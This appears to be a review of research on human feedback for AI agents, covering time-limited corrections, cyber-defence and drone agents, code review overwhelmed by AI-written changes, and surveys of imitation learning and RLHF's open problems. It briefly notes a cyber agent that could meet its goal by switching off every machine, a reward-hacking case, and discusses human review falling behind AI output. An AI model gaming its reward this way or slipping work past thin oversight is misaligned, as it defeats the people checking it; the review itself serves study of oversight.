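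People can avoid the time limit by judging recordings afterwards, as they do when they compare clips. They can replay a fast movement and, if enough cameras recorded it, look at it from several angles. But they can't stop the behaviour while it is happening.

Slowing down a simulator gives people time to react as well as to think, but the training then depends on how accurate the simulator is. If it leaves out effects such as a slipping wheel or an unreliable radio link, a correction that is well timed in simulation can be wrong in the real world.

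Designers could also delay the agent's real actions. Firoiu and colleagues did this to make contests between agents and people fairer. They put each action in a queue, and the game carried it out a fixed number of steps later. A queue could also give a person time to block an action, though the researchers did not use it for this.

Delays of up to a third of a second clearly lowered scores in five of six Atari games, with mixed results in the sixth. With a delay, the agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the action takes effect. Adding a network that predicts the next few frames helped in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game. With a delay of 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, an agent with this network won three of eight games against a professional player, while one without it lost all six. At 18 frames, the predictions took too long to compute and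 the agent could no longer keep up with the game. The average person needs 15 frames just to react, which left little time to judge an action.

An agent can also ask a person before it makes an important decision. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh first train policies for many possible preferences, such as different speeds and lanes. During the drive, the program tracks the probability of each preference and works out how much an answer would improve its next decision.

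Suppose the car is stuck behind a slower one. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 2 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 8. If both types of passenger are equally likely, either action is worth 6 on average. If the car could ask which type it was carrying and get a reliable answer, it would choose the better action each time, for an average of 9. Asking is worth the difference, 3, and the program asks if this exceeds a chosen threshold. The answer immediately changes the probabilities it assigns to the two types, without retraining.

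Twenty-two people tried the system in a driving simulation. The car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% for a program that asked when it was uncertain and 11.3% for one that asked at random. It also asked slightly fewer questions than either. However, the method assumes that people answer at once. A car travelling at 25 metres a second would go another 75 metres during a three-second delay, and might miss its chance to overtake. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting important decisions several steps ahead, but they haven't tested this.

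Judging whole plans gives people still more time, because one decision can cover many actions. Someone might choose a drone's route and leave the steering to a program. But they have to predict how the plan will turn out, and they give up control over how the program carries it out. If something unexpected happens partway through, the plan they approved may no longer be a good one.

### Defending a computer network

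Detecting an attack quickly is of little use if the response comes too late. On the evening before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released a program that made computers unusable by deleting software they needed to start up. Security engineers analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023).

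Lohn and colleagues reviewed research on agents that would respond to cyberattacks on their own, such as by isolating an infected computer. Such an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. Without approval, it might shut down an essential service or wipe a healthy machine. The researchers propose basing the agent's freedom to act on how complicated an action is and how much damage a mistake would do. People could still make some decisions in time, because copying large files takes a while and attackers may deliberately move slowly to avoid detection.

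These are proposals, and the agents that researchers had tested by June 2023 worked in very simple simulations. Lohn and colleagues found no such system in operational use. The second CAGE Challenge, a well-known competition, had a network of 13 computers and 158 possible defensive actions, and the winning agent considered only 36 of them. A real network has far more possible actions, since even ten computers that each run ten programs with ten security settings have 1,000 settings in total.

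Specifying the agent's goal is also hard. An agent rewarded for keeping malicious software off every machine can succeed by switching them all off. Copying experienced operators could avoid this problem, but operators differ. Ravari, Jiang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Learning of Defense Policies Conditioned on Human Factor Models*, describe each operator with three numbers, for fatigue, risk tolerance and expertise. An operator with a fatigue score of 0.2, for example, acts in time on only 20% of occasions.

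They used a form of adversarial imitation in which both networks also receive these numbers. In the CAGE network, the resulting policies matched the reward of each type of operator more closely than a single policy trained on everyone's records. But every operator was a program with the three numbers built in, and the learning method received the correct values. The experiment shows that mixing the records of different operators can make the copy worse, but not that a program can recognise fatigue in a real person, whose attention probably lapses less regularly. An accurate copy of a tired operator would also respond slowly, so it might help predict what that person will do next but would be a poor replacement.

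### Defending an airport against drones

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) did include people in its experiments. Despite the title, these took place in a two-dimensional simulator, where five defending drones had to get within ten metres of a single attacking drone before it reached an airport's restricted zone.

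Eleven people, most of whom had no experience with drones, first controlled all five defenders by clicking on a map. In a later session, they watched trained drones and redirected them when necessary. The researchers kept 500 successful episodes of each kind and used them to train new agents with Hester and colleagues' method from the Atari experiments.

In the harder scenario, the attacker approached by way of a randomly chosen point. The results were:

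- People controlling all the drones themselves won 64% of the time.
- Agents trained with corrections won more than 80% of the time after 1,000 practice episodes. Agents without human help took at least 3,500 episodes to reach 80%, and the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 5,000 or more.
- Agents trained with full human demonstrations also learned faster than agents without help, but did no better than agents trained with 500 recordings of an already trained agent.

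The corrected episodes also covered more of the airspace than episodes recorded by people or agents alone, which may be why they were more useful. Participants found correcting the drones less mentally demanding and less frustrating than controlling them. However, correcting may have felt easier because that session always came second, after participants had practiced, and because the drones could already do most of the task.

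The experiment also wasn't a hard test of how fast people can respond. The attacker started about 1,000 metres away and flew at no more than 10 metres a second, which left around 100 seconds to respond, and users could pause the simulation. It had only one attacker, and the defenders communicated perfectly. Five people correcting a hundred drones against a coordinated attack would face a very different problem.

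### Planning a military operation

In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) list what such methods would lack in a military headquarters. They tested nothing, but most of them work at the US Army Research Laboratory, so their list shows where a potential user thinks current methods fall short.

One proposal is a program that suggests several plans for an operation while officers compare them, correct them or rule out certain actions. The officers could have anywhere from minutes to days. With little time, the program might show fewer plans, run fewer simulations of each, or ask for a simple choice instead of detailed comments. Existing methods that account for a time limit mostly use it only to decide when to stop computing.

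The number of people available can change too. Most methods learn from one person, or treat several people's answers as if they came from one. Methods that do combine different people's answers often need them all in advance. In a headquarters, officers may lose contact, hand over to someone else halfway through, or disagree. Averaging their answers could hide a warning given by the only person who has noticed a danger. Madison and colleagues expected simple applications within about five years and advanced ones by 2040.

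### More work than people can check

Even when each action is slow, there can be too many for people to review. A reward model can score the ones they have no time to see. This is acceptable when an agent is practicing a game, but less so when each piece of work goes into use and someone is responsible for it.

Computer code is now a clear case of work growing faster than people's capacity to check it. In June 2025, a software company's technology chief set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers up to April 2026. By then, there were 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many to handle.

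The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The same team also produced 310 changes for every 100 it had produced before, so the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The remaining reviews also became less thorough. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, while about half of changes still received an approval without comment. Automated review rose from 19% of changes to 84%.

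The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. This is reassuring, but it reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. It wouldn't include a security hole that nobody has found, or code that nobody on the team understands.

It isn't clear that people generally check AI's code less than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable use of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with it. But this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. The review rate for those the study calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many AI agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

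Developers already use AI to cope with the volume of code they review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by volume. However, its data are correlational, and developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review.

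When a program chooses which code changes people review, its mistakes can go unnoticed because nobody checks the changes it wrongly considers safe. Reviewing a random sample avoids this problem. If careful reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen changes and find no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%. A company can use this estimate to judge whether its automated checks are good enough, but sampling won't catch a particular fault before the code goes into use.

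### When old feedback no longer fits

People's feedback applies to the conditions in which they gave it. Suppose attackers always entered a network through the same program, and the operators learned to switch it off. If the attackers find another way in, a policy cloned from the operators will keep switching off the old program.

A learned reward can stay useful for longer if it describes the goal, such as keeping the servers free of intruders. The agent can then practise against the new attack using the same reward. But a reward learned from people's choices may also reflect which tactics used to work. Knox and colleagues showed that when people choose by regret, the learned reward captures how good each action was under the conditions of the time. Such a reward would still favour switching off the old program, and practising with it would reinforce the outdated tactic.

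Lohn and colleagues report that trained network-defence agents struggle when an attacker changes tactics or the simulated network changes slightly. Even adding a computer to the network is a problem, because the agent's neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Retraining can also take too long. The simulations for an agent that learned to play the video game Dota 2 ran for ten months, and a real network and the attacks on it might change again in that time.

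In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with language models, keeping all the earlier labels when new ones arrived worked best, but the simulated labeller's standards never changed. If an opponent has changed tactics, old labels about those tactics may contradict the new ones. It would then make sense to give recent labels more weight, while keeping older ones about the goal.

Training an agent for several possible preferences in advance avoids some retraining. Myers and colleagues' car can adapt to a passenger who answers a few questions because its training covered many combinations of speed, lane and following distance. It can't adapt this way to a preference its training didn't cover, such as avoiding bumpy roads.

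An agent also needs a way to detect that conditions have changed. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same driving data and measured how much their chosen actions differed. They recorded this disagreement whenever the operator took over, and averaged the last quarter of the values to get a warning threshold. They suggest handing control to a more cautious program whenever the disagreement exceeds this threshold. This could detect a road unlike any in the training data. But if another driver looks the same as before and starts to behave differently, the networks may still choose similar actions, and a collision could happen without warning.

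## What do the surveys of these methods cover, and where do they disagree?

No survey covers all the methods in the previous sections. Most cover either demonstrations or comparisons, and both kinds give little space to teaching an agent while it acts.

Surveys differ in where they place a method because they define their fields differently. T-REX, for example, learns a reward from ranked recordings. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) treats it as imitation because the agent learns from recorded behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites this line of work as human feedback because somebody ranks the recordings. Kaufmann and colleagues also count rankings as feedback, but they survey only methods that collect feedback during training, and T-REX can get its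 ranking beforehand.

### Surveys of demonstrations

*A survey of robot learning from demonstration* (Argall, Chernova, Veloso and Browning, 2009) appeared before neural networks became dominant in the field. It sorts methods by how people record the examples and how a program derives a policy from them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field by whether the agent learns the behaviour itself or the hidden objective behind it. It is written partly for machine-learning experts who don't know the problems that arise with robots.

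Zare and colleagues start from the same division and add two groups, adversarial imitation and imitation from observation. In imitation from observation, the recordings show what happened but not which actions the expert took, as in a YouTube video. They also sort the remedies for compounding error by whether the agent consults an expert during training, earns reward for staying near the recorded situations, or keeps to familiar situations without either kind of help. Among the methods that consult an expert, human-gated DAgger lets the person decide when to step in, while "robot-gated" methods leave that decision to the program. ThriftyDAgger, for example, requests help only when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, and keeps within a budget that the user sets.

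Their survey also describes a weakness of cloning called the copycat problem. Experts often repeat their previous action, so a policy that can infer its own last action may simply learn to repeat it. A car trained this way might stay stopped after the light turns green.

The most recent of these surveys, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), sorts methods into explicit imitation, where the recordings include the expert's actions, implicit imitation, where they don't, and inverse reinforcement learning. Of the 31 works it reviews in detail, 15 are explicit, 11 implicit and 5 inverse reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis chose this scheme because they see implicit imitation as one of the field's main recent trends. The counts are weak evidence for that, since the authors selected the papers and wrote two of the 11 implicit ones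 themselves.

The scheme also classifies works both by what the recordings contain and by what the program infers from them. Two of the five works on inverse reinforcement learning use recordings without actions, so they would fit the implicit category equally well.

The surveys disagree about how to classify generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the agent's behavior from the operator's. Zare and colleagues present it as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put it under explicit imitation because it never recovers an explicit reward. That classification fits Ho and Ermon's original algorithm better than its successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which can recover a reusable reward.

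### Surveys of comparisons

Wirth and colleagues organise their 2017 survey around the choices a designer has to make. These include what people compare, what the program learns, how to pick questions, and how to work out which steps led to a preference. Their summary table has 15 entries, some of which cover several papers by the same group. In two entries the program learns a policy directly, in two it learns to predict preferences, and in 11 it learns what the survey calls a utility function.

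Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same survey as mainly about methods that learn policies without deriving a reward model. That description is defensible if only step-by-step scores count as rewards. In some of the 11 entries, the utility scores a single step, as a reward does. In others, it scores a whole trajectory or how well the agent could do from a given situation. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Wirth and colleagues, a step-by-step reward transfers easily to a new setting, while a score for long-term prospects depends on one particular optimal policy.

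Abdelkareem and colleagues extend this framework to neural networks, theoretical guarantees and benchmarks. Their review appeared on arXiv in 2024, but Kaufmann and colleagues date it to 2022, the year of its latest references. The review confusingly calls PEBBLE an offline method because the agent learns from stored experience, although the agent keeps collecting more. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use "offline" to mean training on fixed recordings, with no further practice.

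Kaufmann and colleagues set four conditions for the work they cover:

- The program learns a reward model and trains the policy on it.
- Human feedback is the only source of information about the goal.
- People give feedback interactively, during training.
- The agent never has to wait for an answer, and the person doesn't have to be present all the time.

They check 13 surveys of neighbouring fields against these conditions, and none fully meets all four. In a separate table they rate seven more closely related surveys on five topics. Only their own survey covers all five, which is unsurprising because they chose the topics. Their rating of Casper and colleagues seems harsh. They mark that survey as not covering the collection of labels, although it discusses at length who the evaluators are, what mistakes they make and how to select examples for them.

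The last condition excludes most live teaching, including TAMER, COACH and human-gated DAgger, because a person has to watch the agent throughout. GUIDE also fails the second condition, because it uses the task's own reward too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention TAMER and COACH in their history of the field but concentrate on less direct methods. This focus suits long training runs in a simulator but leaves out the situations where late feedback does the most harm. Zare and colleagues cover interventions but not praise and punishment by button. Broader surveys that Kaufmann and colleagues list, such as Najar and Chetouani's on human advice (2021), cover those.

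### Which problems can RLHF solve?

Casper and colleagues' survey lists 23 problems with RLHF, sorted by the stage of training where they arise. It reviews over 250 papers, with a focus on language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a LessWrong post that introduces it. The survey distinguishes tractable problems, which better methods could deal with within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which would take a method other than RLHF to overcome.

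| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, such as careless mistakes | 4, such as tasks too hard for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1, the cost of testing it | 4, such as one reward for people who disagree |
| Policy | 4, such as answers that become less varied | 2, such as pursuing the wrong goal despite correct rewards |
| Training both together | 2, such as errors that build up as the policy shapes its own training data | none |

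One of the fundamental problems is that every type of feedback trades detail against effort. Casper and colleagues give an example of what comparisons lose. Evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. They see that action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and judge it to be worth 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to them would score A about 0.4 higher than B, even though the evaluators' own judgements of B average 4. Numerical scores would reveal B's higher average, but they take people more effort to give.

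A 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues is part of the evidence that some tasks are too hard to judge. In it, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Casper and colleagues call the line between tractable and fundamental problems "soft", and the problem of an evaluator's limited view shows why. They class it as tractable, and one remedy, showing the evaluator more, still counts as RLHF. But later results from Lang and colleagues show that if the view stays limited, even knowing exactly how it is limited is not always enough to solve the problem. The problem is therefore reliably tractable only where somebody can provide a fuller view.

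The line also depends on the definition of RLHF. Casper and colleagues define it as always including a reward model, which excludes direct preference optimisation. But policies trained with direct preference optimisation also get worse when training goes too far, so they share one of RLHF's fundamental problems.

Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should combine RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways. They concede that such safeguards may be hard to find, because many of the 23 problems also affect other kinds of machine learning.

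### What studies with robots and real people have measured

Coroiu and colleagues, who ran the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, also reviewed research on robots that learn from the people they work with. They searched one database, Scopus, for papers from 2020 to 2025. Two people independently screened the titles and abstracts of 199 records, and the review included 20 papers.

The review included only studies that used real participants and measured effects in both directions, from person to robot and from robot to person. The 20 studies therefore don't show what share of the field tests its methods on people. Ten of them were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Coroiu and colleagues identify five larger studies, but say the participants in those studies did not represent the people who would eventually use the robots.

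The studies measured:

| Measure | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback people gave | 8 |
| Satisfaction | 5 |
| Mental workload | 5 |
| Robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions | 4 |
| Correctness of the feedback | 2 |
| Timing of the feedback | 1 |
| Trust | 1 |
| How safe people felt | 1 |

Researchers have thus counted answers far more often than they have checked whether the answers were correct or well timed. This gap is serious for robots that share a room with people, and it led Coroiu and colleagues to test the timing of feedback.

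Definitions also affect the review by Coroiu and colleagues. It counts demonstrations as feedback, which Kaufmann and colleagues do not. It uses "correction" for a signal that the robot did something undesirable, while Casper and colleagues use the word for an improved version of the behaviour. The search terms included "human feedback" and "user preference" but not "demonstration" or "intervention", so the review probably missed some relevant work. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no settled vocabulary and that their search may have missed papers that use other terms.

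### Claims that later work has overtaken

Abdelkareem and colleagues' review is the most out of date. They knew of only one algorithm with a proven limit on the number of questions and practice steps it needs. Wang, Liu and Jin have since proved such limits for a much wider range of problems. Abdelkareem and colleagues also reported no work on preference-based learning where mistakes are dangerous, which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) now addresses. They suggested dialogue as a future application, although ChatGPT was already in wide use when their review appeared on arXiv.

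Abdelkareem and colleagues also suggested scoring actions by their advantage, to relax most methods' assumption that both clips start in the same situation. This suggestion has worked out well, and contrastive preference learning does something very similar by scoring actions by regret. They also warned that leading methods do badly when teachers make mistakes. This is still largely true, although methods such as PB² have reduced the effect of those mistakes in some tests.

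Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had published research on how the instructions given to evaluators affect the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments with the delivery game have since partly filled this gap, though rewording a question could have a larger or smaller effect on people who judge chatbots.

Zare and colleagues report that ordinary cloned policies struggle to switch decisively between behaviours, and that policies that score possible actions instead of outputting one often do better. Pan and colleagues compared plain regression with flow policies, and their results make this weakness look less important. However, they didn't test the action-scoring policies that Zare and colleagues describe, and few of their benchmarks require a decisive switch.

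### Which survey to read

| Survey | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Argall and colleagues, 2009 | Ways of recording demonstrations for robots | Modern neural networks |
| Osa and colleagues, 2018 | Machine-learning experts new to robotics | Work since 2018 |
| Zare and colleagues, 2023 | Newcomers to imitation, and readers interested in interventions | Praise and punishment while the agent acts |
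| Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025 | Learning from video and other recordings without actions | DAgger, which is not among the 31 works |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2017 | Early preference methods and their assumptions | Nearly all work with neural networks |
| Abdelkareem and colleagues, written by 2022 | A short overview of early theory and benchmarks | Chatbots and later theory |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023, later revised | The fullest account of learning a reward from feedback | Demonstrations and live teaching |
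| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Risks, auditing and what companies should disclose | Theory, and most work on robots |
| Coroiu and colleagues, 2026 | Planning a study with robots and real people | Studies that measure effects in only one direction |
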